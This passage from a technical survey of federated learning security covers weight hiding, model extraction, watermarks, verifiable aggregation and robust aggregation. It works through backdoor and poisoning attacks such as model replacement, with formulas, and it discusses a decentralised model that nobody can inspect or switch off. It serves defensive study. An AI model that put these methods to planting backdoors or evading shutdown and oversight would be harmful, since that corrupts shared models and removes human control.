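A participant can also store the whole model in a TEE. The model's owner checks the attestation and then encrypts the weights so that only the TEE can read them. *Federated Discrete Denoising Diffusion Model for Molecular Generation with OpenFL* (2025) describes Intel's OpenFL framework as designed to run efficiently in TEEs, and credits TEEs with preventing users from copying the model out. A TEE should also stop participants from tampering with the training program, since *A performance analysis of VM-based Trusted Execution Environments for Confidential Federated Learning* (2025) lists integrity of the running code among its guarantees. However, the TEE has to protect the model from a participant who has the hardware on their own premises.

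Shuffling the weights takes much less computation, but it hides them only from the server. If a layer computes $2x_1 + 3x_2$, swapping the two weights and also the two inputs leaves the result unchanged. *Tazza* (Lee, Jin and colleagues, 2024) applies this to whole networks. The participants in a round agree on a secret order by sharing a random seed. After training, each participant rearranges the rows and columns of its weight matrices in that order, and the server averages the rearranged models without knowing which weight belongs to which input.

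Every participant knows the order and can restore the original model, so Tazza does not stop a participant from copying it. Any one participant can also give the seed to the server. Lee and colleagues do not claim protection against either, because their threat model assumes that only the server tries to learn secrets.

Even the server might be able to undo the shuffling. It sent out the first model in its original order, and one round of training may change most weights only slightly. The server could therefore search for the order that brings the returned weights closest to the ones it sent.

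### Splitting the model so that nobody can assemble it

A large network can run across many computers, each holding a block of consecutive layers called a stage. Each computer passes its stage's output, known as activations, to the next. In *Unextractable Protocol Models*, Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026) use this arrangement to let strangers train a model that none of them can take away. They work at Pluralis, which wants participants to supply computing power in return for a share of the model's revenue. If any participant could leave with the finished model and sell access to it, little revenue would be left to share.

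Unlike hospitals in a federation, the participants contribute computers rather than private records, and the training data can be public. Anyone who holds a stage sees the activations that reach it. The method protects the weights, but it isn't designed to protect the data.

An attacker can get around splitting the model by leaving and rejoining under new names until it has held every stage. To make the collected pieces useless, the protocol keeps changing the weights at the boundaries between stages without changing what the whole model computes.

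Let $V$ be the last weight matrix of one stage and $U$ the first of the next. If $X$ is the input to $V$, the two matrices together compute $XVU$. For any invertible matrix $M$, the product $MM^{-1}$ is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, so it can go in the middle:

$$XVU = XV(MM^{-1})U = X(VM)(M^{-1}U)$$

The first stage picks a random $M$, sends it to the next stage and replaces $V$ with $VM$. The next stage replaces $U$ with $M^{-1}U$. Both then delete $M$.

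For example, suppose the first stage sends the activations (4, 1) and the next stage has the weights (2, 3). The result is 4 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 11. If $M$ is a quarter-turn, the activations become (−1, 4), the weights become (−3, 2), and the result is still 3 + 8 = 11. But an attacker who combines the old first stage with the new second stage gets 4 × (−3) + 1 × 2 = −10.

The stages repeat this with a new matrix at regular intervals, for instance every 30 seconds. An attacker who copied the first stage at step $t$ and the next at a later step $t'$ needs the product of all the matrices in between:

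$$V_t\,(M_{t+1} M_{t+2} \cdots M_{t'})\,U_{t'} = VU$$

A participant sees the matrices its stage uses while assigned to that stage, so an attacker could connect two pieces from consecutive steps. The protocol therefore makes newcomers wait two steps before assigning them a stage.

Transformers make the attack harder because they have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past its calculations and add it to the output. This path normally has no weights. Long and colleagues insert a matrix $Q$ there, which has to change with the boundaries on both sides:

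$$Q_{\text{new}} = M_{\text{in}}^{-1}\, Q\, M_{\text{out}}$$

Because $Q$ ties the two boundaries together, the attacker can no longer collect the pieces for each boundary separately. According to the paper's analysis, the attacker has to capture all the stages within three consecutive steps.

### The chance of collecting every stage

Suppose the attacker controls a share $p$ of all computers, each of the $S$ stages has $R$ replicas, and the attack lasts $T$ steps. A stage escapes the attacker only if every replica is in other hands at every step. If the weights never change, the probability that the attacker captures all the stages is

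$$\left[1-(1-p)^{RT}\right]^S \approx (pRT)^S$$

With changing weights and skip connections, there are $T-2$ windows of three steps in which the attacker could succeed, so the probability is about

$$(T-2)\left[1-(1-p)^{3R}\right]^S \approx (T-2)(3pR)^S$$

If $p$ = 0.001, $R$ = 10, $S$ = 8 and $T$ = 100, then $pRT$ = 1. Without the random matrices, the approximation gives 1⁸ = 1, or certain success, but the exact expression gives only 2.6%. With the matrices, the result is 98 × 0.03⁸, or about 6 × 10⁻¹¹.

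The difference grows with time, as the paper's exact formulas show for the same $p$, $R$ and $S$:

| Design | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | 2.6% | 99.96% | Almost 100% |
| Changing weights, no skip connections | 0.0000025% | 2.3% | 99.9% |
| Changing weights, skip connections | 6 × 10⁻¹¹ | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 6 × 10⁻⁹ |

By this formula, security requires much more than the honest majority that Long and colleagues say they rely on. If the attacker controls 1% of the computers instead of 0.1%, its chance of success over 100 steps rises to about 0.2%, and over a year of 30-second steps the attacker is almost certain to succeed. This assumes that the protocol reassigns computers to stages at every step. Keeping each computer in the same stage, as Long and colleagues suggest, would slow the attacker.

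But long stays create another problem, because nobody can check that a participant deleted its matrices. Suppose an attacker's computer holds stage 4 for 50 steps and records every step. If the attacker captures stage 3 at the start of that period and stage 5 at the end, it can use the records to connect all three stages. The formula does not count this as a successful attack because the captures are more than three steps apart.

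### Costs and attacks

The constant changes add little overhead. Long and colleagues estimated that using a new matrix every 30 seconds with the language model Llama 3.2 1B made queries take about 3% longer to answer and required 0.1% more bandwidth and 10% more GPU memory. Changing the weights every 100 training steps made training 1.6% slower.

The matrices also did almost no harm to the models. Rounding errors build up with each multiplication, but after 10,000 changes at 32-bit precision, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, had moved by less than 0.01. At lower precision, the participants have to keep a more precise copy of the weights on disk, or the model eventually becomes unusable. Three sizes of GPT-2 trained as well with random rotations as without them.

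The training tests used the Muon optimiser. The more common Adam and AdamW do not work with the method because they keep running averages of squared gradients. Squaring removes the signs, which are needed to convert the averages when the weights change.

An attacker might work out the missing matrices from the activations. If the same input passes through the model at both steps, the activations at a boundary satisfy $X_{t'} = X_t\,(M_{t+1} \cdots M_{t'})$. The attacker, who knows both sets of activations, can solve for the product in brackets. This would take almost no compute compared with training a model. Long and colleagues reply that the attacker is very unlikely to receive identical inputs at both steps. An attacker who also holds an earlier stage could force a match by sending the same made-up activations twice, but other participants could notice that these activations look unusual.

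An attacker may not need identical inputs to recover the rotation. A rotation preserves the distances between activations, so the activations from thousands of ordinary inputs form a cloud of the same shape before and after, but in a different orientation. If the cloud is longer in some directions than in others, comparing the two clouds could reveal much of the rotation. The published experiments do not include this attack.

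They do include an attacker who has collected every stage at different times and tries to repair the model by training it further. The mismatched Llama model started with a perplexity above 60,000, about as bad as random weights. Bringing it down to 20 took at least 60% of the computation needed to train a model from scratch to the same level, and reaching 17 took about 80%.

If the original training cost $100 million, an attacker would still have to spend $60 million to $80 million. That excludes most participants, but perhaps not a rival company. It also falls short of the standard Pluralis had set itself. In *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, Long (2024) defined a model as unextractable if getting a usable copy requires more computation than training one from scratch.

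The experiments with changing weights used simulations on single machines and models of about a billion parameters or fewer. They did not cover side channels, such as timing, through which a computer can leak information. Pluralis has also trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model over the internet, in a public run separate from these experiments.

### A model that nobody can switch off

The same property that prevents theft also makes safety checks harder. Long and colleagues warn that outsiders could not inspect or disable the weights of such a model, which could help people run harmful AI services without fear of a takedown. They propose that a diverse group of participants jointly monitor the model's behaviour and publish their measurements.

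Long uses the term "No-Off Problem" for the inability of any one party to halt a collectively trained model. He argues that decentralised training would still reduce the overall risk from advanced AI, because it is more transparent than training inside a company and gives more people access and a say in decisions. The code and training data can be open, but researchers need the weights to look for hidden behaviour inside the model, and this design withholds the weights from everyone.

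Shutting the model down would require participants to cooperate. In the example with ten replicas of each stage, the model would stop if all ten holders of one stage switched off their computers together before any of them passed the stage on to a replacement, and it would be lost if nobody had a backup. A court that wanted to stop the model would have to identify and reach all ten holders, possibly in ten countries, whereas a company's model has one operator.

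### Copying a model by querying it

None of these methods stops a participant who is allowed to use the finished model from copying its behavior. The participant can send the model inputs, record its outputs and train another model to reproduce them.

Anyone who can query a simple model can copy it with few queries. If a bank's fraud score is a weighted sum of 20 inputs plus a constant, 21 queries reveal it exactly. Setting all the inputs to 0 gives the constant, and setting one input at a time to 1 gives each weight. Copying a neural network takes many more queries, and the copy is usually only approximate. Long and colleagues cite researchers who imitated machine translation systems by querying them, and others who recovered one layer of a commercial language model with a limited number of queries.

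This attacker does not need any stages, so the effort of repairing mismatched ones is irrelevant. A participant also has an advantage over most outsiders because it already has suitable inputs. A hospital that uses the shared model to read 200 scans a day collects 73,000 predictions a year without doing anything suspicious. In Pencil, data providers receive the model's predictions on their own records even during training.

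Marx and colleagues acknowledge that their system does not prevent someone from copying the model through queries, and suggest query limits or differential privacy as future work. A limit of 200 queries a day would not have stopped the hospital. Adding noise to the answers makes them less useful for copying the model, but also less useful to doctors. The model's owner could slow copying by returning only a diagnosis instead of a probability for each disease. Liu and colleagues exclude attacks based only on predictions from their analysis of Pencil.

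Hiding the weights can still be worthwhile, because a participant that would otherwise get an exact copy of the model for free has to pay to train its own, which may be worse. How much worse depends on the model and on the inputs the participant has.

### Tracing a leaked copy

If the participants have to receive the weights, the owner can still try to identify a stolen copy. A common method is to train the model to give unusual answers to a set of secret trigger inputs. The owner can later test a suspected copy by sending it the triggers, without seeing its weights. With ten triggers and ten possible answers to each, a model answering at random would give all ten of the trained answers once in ten billion attempts on average.

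A watermark of this kind can prove that a model came from the federation, but *EmbTracker* (2026), a paper on language models, points out that it cannot identify who leaked it. To identify the leaker, the server has to give each participant a copy with its own watermark, as in *Traceable Black-box Watermarks for Federated Learning* (2025). If a stolen model responds to hospital 1's triggers but not to those of hospitals 2 and 3, it was probably hospital 1's copy. The server must keep the triggers secret and make sure that one hospital's copy does not respond to another's triggers. This is harder than in ordinary watermarking because every round of averaging tends to mix the copies.

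A thief can try to remove the watermark by fine-tuning the model, pruning it (deleting less important weights), or making small random changes to it. Fine-tuning on ordinary data may leave the response to the triggers intact because nothing in that data resembles them, but enough further training can erase it. A partly erased watermark can still identify the model. In the example, a model guessing at random would get eight or more of the ten triggers right only about once in 2.7 million attempts.

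Collusion is harder to deal with. If two hospitals compare their copies and find a weight that is 0.31 in one and 0.37 in the other, they can suspect that the watermarks caused the difference. They can then average the copies, which may weaken both watermarks so much that neither hospital can be identified. According to *BlackCATT* (2026), researchers have rarely addressed this, and earlier solutions worked only for shallow networks and simple tasks. BlackCATT accounts for collusion when training the watermarks into the model, and adjusts the triggers during training instead of fixing them in advance.

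Ghinani and Sadredini consider watermarks insufficient for hospitals and banks because watermarks help only after a theft. A watermark may also be missing from a copy trained on the model's answers, since the thief would have had no reason to query the secret triggers.

Individual watermarks conflict with some of the other defences too. The server has to read the model to insert them, so the model can't be hidden from the server. Hospitals that compare hashes to check that they all received the same model would find that every copy differs, and could not tell a watermark from an attack on their data. The hospitals also have to trust the server not to frame them, because it has every hospital's copy and could leak one itself.

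## Checking that the server aggregated correctly

An aggregate is correct if it equals the agreed combination of the updates the participants submitted. Encrypting the updates does not guarantee this. In the earlier homomorphic encryption example, the server can add 5,000 to the encrypted total of 7,413 without any key, and the hospitals will decrypt 71 instead of 21.

A dishonest server can also skip part of the work to save money, leave out a hospital's update, or send back an old model. It might also profit from tampering. In *PriVeriFL*, Wang, Polato and colleagues (2024) give the example of a server that distorts a shared financial model to gain a market advantage.

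A correct aggregate can still be a bad model, as in the earlier example of a hospital that trained on scans with swapped labels. Hospital 3 can also exploit the wrap-around in the arithmetic, as Guo (2022) points out in *Fixing Issues and Achieving Maliciously Secure Verifiable Aggregation in "VeriFL"*. In the masking example, which keeps only the last two digits, submitting 95 instead of 9 turns the sum into 107, so the correct aggregate under the agreed rules is 7.

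A backdoor in the initial weights can survive training even if every later sum is correct. Zhou (2026), in *Verifiable Secure Aggregation via Dual Servers with Linear Tags in Federated Learning*, addresses this by having two servers each send the participants a random seed. The participants generate the initial weights from both seeds, so neither server can choose them.

### Homomorphic hashes

Suppose the model has three weights and the hospitals submit the updates (5, 2, 8), (7, 1, 3) and (9, 4, 6). The correct total is (21, 7, 17). A homomorphic hash is a short fingerprint that lets the hospitals check this total without seeing one another's updates. For weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$, it is

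$$H(w) = g_1^{w_1}\, g_2^{w_2}\, g_3^{w_3}$$

where $g_1$, $g_2$ and $g_3$ are public elements of a suitable mathematical group. Multiplying hashes adds the exponents, so the product of the three hospitals' hashes is $g_1^{21} g_2^{7} g_3^{17}$. This is also the hash of the correct total. Nobody knows a practical way to find a different total with the same hash, even though the method uses no secrets.

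PriVeriFL combines these hashes with encryption and signatures:

1. Each hospital scales its weights to whole numbers, hashes them, and signs the hash. It also signs its number of training examples, $n_i$.
2. It sends these to the server with its encrypted update.
3. The server returns the encrypted weighted total, along with every hospital's hash, $n_i$ and signatures.
4. Each hospital checks the signatures, decrypts the total, and tests whether its hash equals the product of all the $h_i^{n_i}$, where $h_i$ is hospital $i$'s hash.

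Without the signatures, the server could invent hashes to match a false total. The extra traffic is one hash and two signatures per hospital, regardless of model size. Computing a hash takes one exponentiation per weight, so the time is proportional to model size. According to *Towards Verifiable Federated Learning* (2022), early schemes were even slower because they used pairings, a time-consuming operation on elliptic curves, for every weight.

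Check values can also leak the updates they protect. The same update always has the same hash, so if an update has only a few possible values, the server can hash each one and see which matches. Guo found this flaw in his own protocol, VeriFL. PriVeriFL also reveals hashes of unmasked updates, although an update to a large model usually has far too many possible values to guess. *VerSA* describes an attack on another earlier verification method. The attack recovered 98% of encrypted local models within 21 hours.

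**Commitments.** Guo's corrected protocol applies the hash to masked updates, which look random. Each participant first commits to the secrets behind its masks by publishing a hash of those secrets combined with a random number, which fixes the secrets without revealing them. The participants then send their masked updates and the hashes of these updates, and the server publishes the masked total. Once the participants have signed identical records of the hashes and commitments, they open the commitments needed to remove the masks from the total.

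Participants can also check several rounds at once by multiplying each round's total by a random number, adding the results and hashing the sum. This saves them from hashing every total separately, but they may train on a false model for several rounds before they find out.

*Verifiability and Privacy in Federated Learning through Context-Hiding Multi-Key Homomorphic Authenticators* (Bottoni, Zizzo et al., 2025) attaches a homomorphic authenticator to each update. The server can combine these authenticators into one for the sum of the updates, and participants can use it to check the sum without learning the individual updates.

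### Random inner products

Replacing exponentiation with ordinary multiplication makes the check much faster. The hospitals agree on a random vector, multiply each weight by the corresponding entry, and add the products. With the vector (10, 3, 25) and arithmetic modulo 101, they get:

| | Weights | Inner product | Modulo 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1 | (5, 2, 8) | 256 | 54 |
| Hospital 2 | (7, 1, 3) | 148 | 47 |
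| Hospital 3 | (9, 4, 6) | 252 | 50 |
| Server's total | (21, 7, 17) | 656 | 50 |

The hospitals' values add up to 151, which is 50 modulo 101 and matches the server's total. If the server returned (21, 7, 18), the last value would be 75, so the check would fail. Each hospital's inner product reveals something about that hospital's update, so the hospitals mask or secret-share these values and reveal only their sum.

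Let $e$ be the difference between the returned total and the correct one, $v$ the random vector, and $q$ the size of the field, which is 101 here. A wrong total passes only if

$$v_1 e_1 + v_2 e_2 + v_3 e_3 \equiv 0 \pmod q$$

At least one entry of $e$ is not zero, say $e_3$. Because $q$ is prime, exactly one value of $v_3$ solves the equation for each choice of $v_1$ and $v_2$. So the error goes undetected for $q^2$ of the $q^3$ possible vectors, and the probability of missing it is $1/q$, or about 1% in the example. The same argument gives $1/q$ for a model with a million weights. Zhou uses a prime just above $2^{60}$, which makes the probability about one in $10^{18}$.

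In Zhou's tests, a participant took 8.2 milliseconds to make the check value for 20,000 weights and 9.5 milliseconds to verify the total. For 80,000 weights, these steps took 32 and 38 milliseconds. The check value was 8 bytes in both cases. OPSA, a scheme that uses exponentiation, took about 130 milliseconds for each step at 80,000 weights. Zhou copied that figure from the OPSA paper, so the hardware was different. RVFL, which multiplies the whole model by a random matrix, took 6.2 seconds to make its check values for 20,000 weights and 58 seconds for 40,000.

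### When the server knows the random vector

The probability of $1/q$ applies only if the server chooses its answer without knowing the vector. If it knows that the vector is (10, 3, 25), it can add 3 to the first weight and subtract 10 from the second. These changes cancel in the inner product (10 × 3 − 3 × 10 = 0), so the false total (24, −3, 17) passes the check.

All participants in VerSA share a secret vector that the server must not learn. Anyone with the secret can compute check values that match a false result, even though these values are as long as the model. In a federation of thousands of phones, the server's operator would therefore need to control only one phone to forge a result.

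A safer approach is to choose the vector after the server has sent its total. VCD-FL does this, but its participants have to negotiate the vector, which creates a lot of traffic. EIFL, the October 2026 scheme that hides the model with masks, avoids the negotiation. Each participant hashes the masked total it received and uses the hash as the seed for the random vector. The participants then exchange signed, masked inner products through the server. If the server changes the total, the vector changes too, so nobody has to keep the vector secret.

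With 100 participants, computing the inner product took 35 milliseconds for 20,000 weights and 89 milliseconds for 100,000. Verifying the total took another 6 and 31 milliseconds, respectively, and checking signatures added about 46 milliseconds. The check data stayed at 7.8 KB per participant. In tests by Liao and colleagues, EIFL verified faster than VeriFL, VerSA, VOSA and VCD-FL.

A server can attack EIFL by searching for a false total that passes the check. It has the true masked total, so for each candidate it can compute the hash, derive the vector and test the inner product before it sends anything. Each candidate passes with probability $1/q$. If $q$ were 101, the server would have a 99% chance of success within 500 tries.

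The server needs only one false total that passes the check, and finding one takes about $q$ tries on average, regardless of the model's size. Liao and colleagues instead put the work at $2^{lM}$ steps for $M$ weights of $l$ bits each, arguing that the server would have to search all possible models. If the server changes only a few weights near the end of the list, it can reuse most of the hash calculation and may need only a few entries of the vector. A graphics card could then try billions of candidates in minutes, enough to defeat the check when it uses a 32-bit field.

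Whether EIFL is vulnerable therefore depends on the length of the vector's entries, which Liao and colleagues do not specify. Their traffic figures imply 80 bytes of check data per participant. A standard signature would take up 64 bytes, leaving 16 bytes, or 128 bits, for the inner product. If the vector's entries are also 128 bits long, the search is infeasible, but if they are 16 bits long, like the weights, about 65,000 tries would be enough. Even Zhou's 60-bit field, which is ample for a secret vector, would leave little safety margin here. A server testing a billion candidates per second would need 37 years, but a thousand such servers would need two weeks. A longer field or several independent vectors would fix this with little overhead.

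### Omission and replay

A server can leave out an update without returning a wrong sum. In PriVeriFL, the server publishes a list of whose updates arrived in time. If it marks hospital 3 as absent and returns (12, 3, 11), that total matches the hashes of hospitals 1 and 2. *FOVA* (Zhu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) explains that nobody can distinguish this from a genuine dropout, so a protocol that tolerates dropouts can only provide a weaker guarantee. A server that leaves out the same hospital every round could produce a model that works badly for that hospital's patients.

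Hospital 3 can at least notice that its name is missing and telephone the others, but a phone that takes part in training has no way to contact the other participants. Requiring a minimum number of participants limits how many the server can omit. In Guo's protocol with ten hospitals and a threshold of seven, the server can omit at most three. Zhou's second server does not help because the two servers count only participants that both report, so either server can exclude a participant by not reporting it.

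The server can also replay a whole round. PriVeriFL's signatures, as Wang and colleagues describe them, cover a hash or a number of examples but not the round number. The server could therefore resend an earlier round's total with that round's hashes and signatures, and every prescribed check would pass. A hospital would notice only if it compared the hash listed under its name with the one it had just sent.

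Guo's protocol prevents this by signing the round number together with the hash. *NFSA* (2026) includes the round number in the check value, and Zhou derives a new random vector from that number each round. *Enhanced Security Verifiable Secure Aggregation Scheme in Federated Learning* lists replay among the attacks that researchers overlook when they assume a semi-honest server.

### Who does the checking

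PriVeriFL uses one server, and the participants check the aggregation. They must stay online to receive the result. The scheme depends on a trusted authority to issue certificates and set up the hash function. In version A, all participants share one decryption key, while version B uses threshold encryption.

PriVeriFL spends most of its measured running time hiding the model rather than checking the sum. For a million weights on a single thread, version A took 73 seconds to encrypt and 21 to decrypt, compared with 8,318 and 2,373 seconds when the same kind of encryption was applied to each weight separately. Version A is faster because it packs many values together and encrypts only the first two decimal places of each weight, so the server can read the rest. Version B took 858 seconds to decrypt when decryption required 20 participants.

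*SealAgg* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses three servers instead, and participants can disconnect as soon as they have uploaded their updates. Before encrypting its update, each participant adds the results of two hidden inner products and a "heartbeat" value that ties the update to its context. The servers add up these values together with the weights and do all the checking. This suits phones better than PriVeriFL does, but participants have to rely on servers they do not control to report a bad result. Gao and colleagues describe the overhead of checking as small relative to the total, which makes it hard to compare with PriVeriFL because a small share of a large total can still be large.

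Other designs also make servers check one another:

- In *TAPAS* (2026), one of two servers holds a tag for each update and compares the sum of the tags with the total that the other server returns.
- In *PRoVeFL* (2026), each server checks the other's work against the participants' commitments. If a check fails, the honest server withholds its part of the decrypted result, and the round stops.
- In *Harnessing Sparsification in Federated Learning* (2025), three servers each rebuild the new model from overlapping shares and compare hashes. A server that tampers with its shares cannot change the model that one of the others computes, so the hashes differ.

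### When a participant helps the server

When a check relies on a secret shared by the participants, any of them can defeat it by giving the secret to the server. VerSA and a later scheme by Eltaras and colleagues therefore guarantee a correct result only if the server colludes with no participant, according to a notice by the cryptology association IACR (2024).

A colluding participant can also do harm without leaking a secret. Suppose the server's operator wants the total to be (30, 30, 30), and hospital 3 is willing to help. If hospital 3 learns that the other two updates add up to (12, 3, 11), it can submit (18, 27, 19) with a valid hash and signature. The server then returns (30, 30, 30), and every check passes because this is the correct sum of the submitted updates.

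PriVeriFL's version A allows this attack because Hospital 3 has the shared key and can decrypt the others' updates before choosing its own. In version B, it could decrypt them only if enough other hospitals helped.

| Scheme | Server colluding with participants |
|---|---|
| VerSA | Not covered; the shared secret leaks |
| Zhou | Covered for the secrecy of updates, not for the correctness of the total |
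| Liao and colleagues | Not covered |
| Wang and colleagues, version B | Claims to withstand fewer colluders than the number needed to decrypt |
| Guo | Proved secure up to a set number of colluders |

Guo's proof covers a malicious server that colludes with fewer than $\min(t, 2t - N)$ of the $N$ participants, where $t$ is the number that must stay online. If seven of ten hospitals must stay online, the proof allows up to three colluders. The proof depends on the commitments, which force the colluders to fix the sum of their updates before they learn the total. The colluders can still submit harmful updates, but they cannot tailor them to the honest hospitals' updates from that round.

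## Protecting the global model from malicious participants

A server that averages correctly will include a malicious update in the average like any other. Protection against malicious participants therefore needs a different combining rule, which researchers call robust aggregation. A limited number of malicious participants should not be able to move the global model far from what the honest participants would have trained without them. If $R$ is the rule, $u_1, \dots, u_n$ are the updates and $\bar{u}_H$ is the average of the honest ones, then

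$$\lVert R(u_1, \dots, u_n) - \bar{u}_H \rVert$$

should stay small whatever the malicious participants send.

### What an attacker may want

An attacker may simply want the model to perform worse on everything, and this kind of damage can be hard to notice. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a handwriting model that could reach 85% accuracy but reaches only 78% to 82% under attack. The operator has no model trained without the attack to compare it with, and may assume that this is the best the data allows. A competitor could profit from the lost accuracy.

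A targeted attack causes errors only on chosen inputs. For example, a dishonest bank might want a shared fraud model to approve payments to one company but work normally for everyone else.

A backdoor causes errors on any input that contains a trigger. For example, a self-driving car might read a stop sign as a speed limit sign if it has a certain sticker on it. The trigger can also be a naturally occurring feature, such as a striped wall behind a car, so the attacker doesn't need to alter the input. Testing the model on ordinary data doesn't reveal a backdoor, because the model does well on inputs without the trigger.

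Attackers can pursue all three goals by poisoning either the data or the update. To poison data, they change the training examples and let the normal program compute the update. Label flipping is the simplest method. In a digit-recognition task, the attacker might relabel every 0 as 9, every 1 as 8, and so on.

To poison an update, the attacker takes control of the training program or writes the update's numbers directly. This can produce much more harmful updates than poisoned training data can. Shejwalkar and colleagues give the example of the function $\max(x, y)$, whose gradient with respect to either input is always 0 or 1. No training example can produce a gradient of 500, but an attacker who writes the update can send 500. Poisoning an update is harder, though, because it requires breaking into the phone's software, while anyone can type nonsense into a phone keyboard.

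### Why averaging fails

Suppose nine participants send +0.1 for one weight and a malicious participant sends −10.9. The sum is 0.9 − 10.9 = −10, so the average is −1, which is ten times as large as the update the other nine sent and in the opposite direction.

The attacker can choose any result. To make the average equal $T$, it sends

$$u_{\text{mal}} = nT - \sum_{\text{honest}} u_i$$

which is 10 × (−1) − 0.9 = −10.9 in the example. Giving participants different weights in the average doesn't help, because the attacker can divide by its own weight. *GuardFed* (2025) attributes the general result to Blanchard and colleagues, who proved that no linear combination of updates can tolerate even one arbitrary participant.

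An attacker must know or guess the other participants' updates to move the global model to an exact target, but can ruin the model without that knowledge. Shejwalkar and colleagues attacked plain averaging by multiplying a harmful update by a huge constant, such as $10^{20}$.

### The first federated backdoors

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues used the same weakness in *How to Backdoor Federated Learning*, published at a conference in 2020. Their attacker trains a model $X$ that does the normal task well but also contains a backdoor, and then tries to make the server adopt it as the new global model. If $G$ is the current global model and $\eta$ is the server's learning rate, which is 1 in ordinary federated averaging, the attacker sends

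$$u_{\text{mal}} = \frac{n}{\eta}\,(X - G)$$

If there are ten participants and an attacker wants to move a weight from 1.0 to 1.3, the attacker sends an update of +3. Late in training, the honest updates are small and partly cancel out, so averaging all ten updates gives a new weight close to 1.0 + 3/10 = 1.3.

The attacker can also make the update less conspicuous by training $X$ on two goals at once:

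$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ano}}$$

The first term rewards correct answers on both the normal task and the backdoor, and the second penalises the model for differing too much from an ordinary one. In one experiment, the backdoor made an image classifier label cars with certain features, such as a striped background, as birds. An attacker who took part in a single round could immediately bring the global model to 100% accuracy on the backdoor task.

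Later attacks refined the method. The distributed backdoor attack splits a trigger into parts and gives each malicious participant one part to train on. Neurotoxin places the backdoor in weights that honest participants rarely change, so later rounds are less likely to erase it. Edge-case attacks use inputs that honest participants are unlikely to have in their data, such as digits in unusual historical handwriting.

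Simple attacks can be more effective than elaborate ones. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 15 attacks against 17 defences in *SoK: Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*. Averaged over the defences on the MNIST digit task, model replacement activated its backdoor 58% of the time but cut ordinary accuracy from 95% to 70%, which an operator would notice. The much older BadNets method, which only adds triggered and mislabelled images to the training data, succeeded 73% of the time and left accuracy at 94%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the method's simplicity, since an attacker has few settings to get wrong.

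### Clipping, medians and trimming

The server can clip each update to a maximum length before averaging, as in differential privacy. It has to clip the updates itself, or check that they were clipped, because a malicious participant would not clip its own.

With a limit of 1, the nine honest updates in the example stay at 0.1, and the attacker's −10.9 becomes −1. The average is (0.9 − 1)/10 = −0.01, which still points in the wrong direction but is a hundred times smaller than before. With a limit of 0.2, the average would be (0.9 − 0.2)/10 = 0.07. A limit below 0.1 would weaken the attacker further but also shorten the honest updates and slow training.

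Clipping gives little protection if participants can exaggerate how much data they have. If the attacker claims enough examples to get 91% of the total weight, like the participant in the earlier averaging example, the clipped average is 0.09 × 0.1 − 0.91 × 1 = −0.90. The server can prevent this by weighting all participants equally or capping the number of examples it counts for each one.

The coordinate median goes further and ignores how extreme a value is. For each weight, the server sorts the values it received and takes the middle one, or the average of the two middle ones. In the example, this gives 0.1, and it would still give 0.1 if the attacker had sent −10.9 million.

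The trimmed mean also sorts the values for each weight. It discards a fraction $\beta$ at each end and averages the rest:

$$\text{TM}(u_1, \dots, u_n) = \frac{1}{(1-2\beta)\,n} \sum_{i=\beta n+1}^{n-\beta n} u_{(i)}$$

Here $u_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest value. With $\beta = 0.1$, the server discards −10.9 and one of the honest values, and the other eight average 0.1. The server has to choose $\beta$ in advance. If two of the ten participants are malicious and the server discards only one value at each end, a huge value can remain in the average.

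### Krum

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, compares whole updates instead of separate weights. It selects the one update that lies closest to its neighbours. The server first assumes a maximum number of malicious participants, $f$, and then proceeds as follows:

1. It measures the distance between every pair of updates.
2. For each update, it finds the $n - f - 2$ nearest others and adds up the squared distances to them.
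3. It applies the update with the lowest total to the global model and discards the rest.

In the example, with $f = 1$, Krum scores each update based on its seven nearest neighbours. The honest updates score 0 because they are identical. The malicious update is 11 away from each of the others, so it scores 7 × 11² = 847, and Krum selects the honest value, 0.1.

Krum uses only one update per round, which wastes most of the participants' work. Multi-Krum, a variant, averages several of the best-scoring updates instead. Both need a lot of computation in large rounds because they compare every pair of complete updates, which means about 12.5 million comparisons for 5,000 participants.

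Comparing whole updates by distance can also miss a large change to a single weight. Suppose a model has a million weights, and honest updates vary randomly around their average with a standard deviation of 0.001 per weight. An honest update is then about $0.001 \times \sqrt{1{,}000{,}000} = 1$ away from the average, and two honest updates are about 1.41 apart. If an attacker sends the honest average but changes one weight by 1, or a thousand standard deviations, the malicious update is also about $\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2} \approx 1.41$ away from an honest one.

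Bulyan closes much of this gap. It uses Krum to select a group of updates and then, for each weight, averages only the values nearest the group's median. However, it needs at least $4f + 3$ participants to tolerate $f$ malicious ones.

### FLTrust and FLAME

FLTrust gives the server a small, clean dataset. In each round the server trains on this data to get its own update, $g_0$, and uses it as a reference:

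1. It measures the cosine of the angle between each participant's update and $g_0$. The cosine is 1 if the two point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.
2. It uses the cosine as a trust score and replaces negative scores with 0.
3. It rescales every update to the length of $g_0$.
4. It averages the rescaled updates, weighted by their trust scores.

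Suppose the server's update for two weights is (1, 0), and three participants send (2, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (−50, 0). Their trust scores are 1, 0.8 and 0. Rescaling shortens the first update to (1, 0) and leaves the second unchanged. The weighted average is (1.64, 0.48)/1.8, or about (0.91, 0.27), and the malicious update has no effect.

This can work even if most participants are malicious, because the server does not compare them with one another. But the scores depend on the server's data, so an honest participant who sends (0, 1) also gets a trust score of 0 if the server has no examples of what that participant learned. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) also object in *MUDGUARD* that keeping a dataset on the server of the same kind as the participants' data violates the premise of federated learning. A federation of hospitals may be able to use a public dataset, but it would have to resemble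 their own patients' data.

FLAME, designed mainly against backdoors, combines three steps. The server groups updates that point in similar directions and discards those outside the main group. It then clips the remaining updates to the median length, so that lengths of 1, 1, 2, 3 and 10 would become 1, 1, 2, 2 and 2. Finally, it averages them and adds Gaussian noise to weaken any remaining backdoor. The noise is proportional to the median length, because clipping to that length limits the effect of any attacker who gets past the first step.

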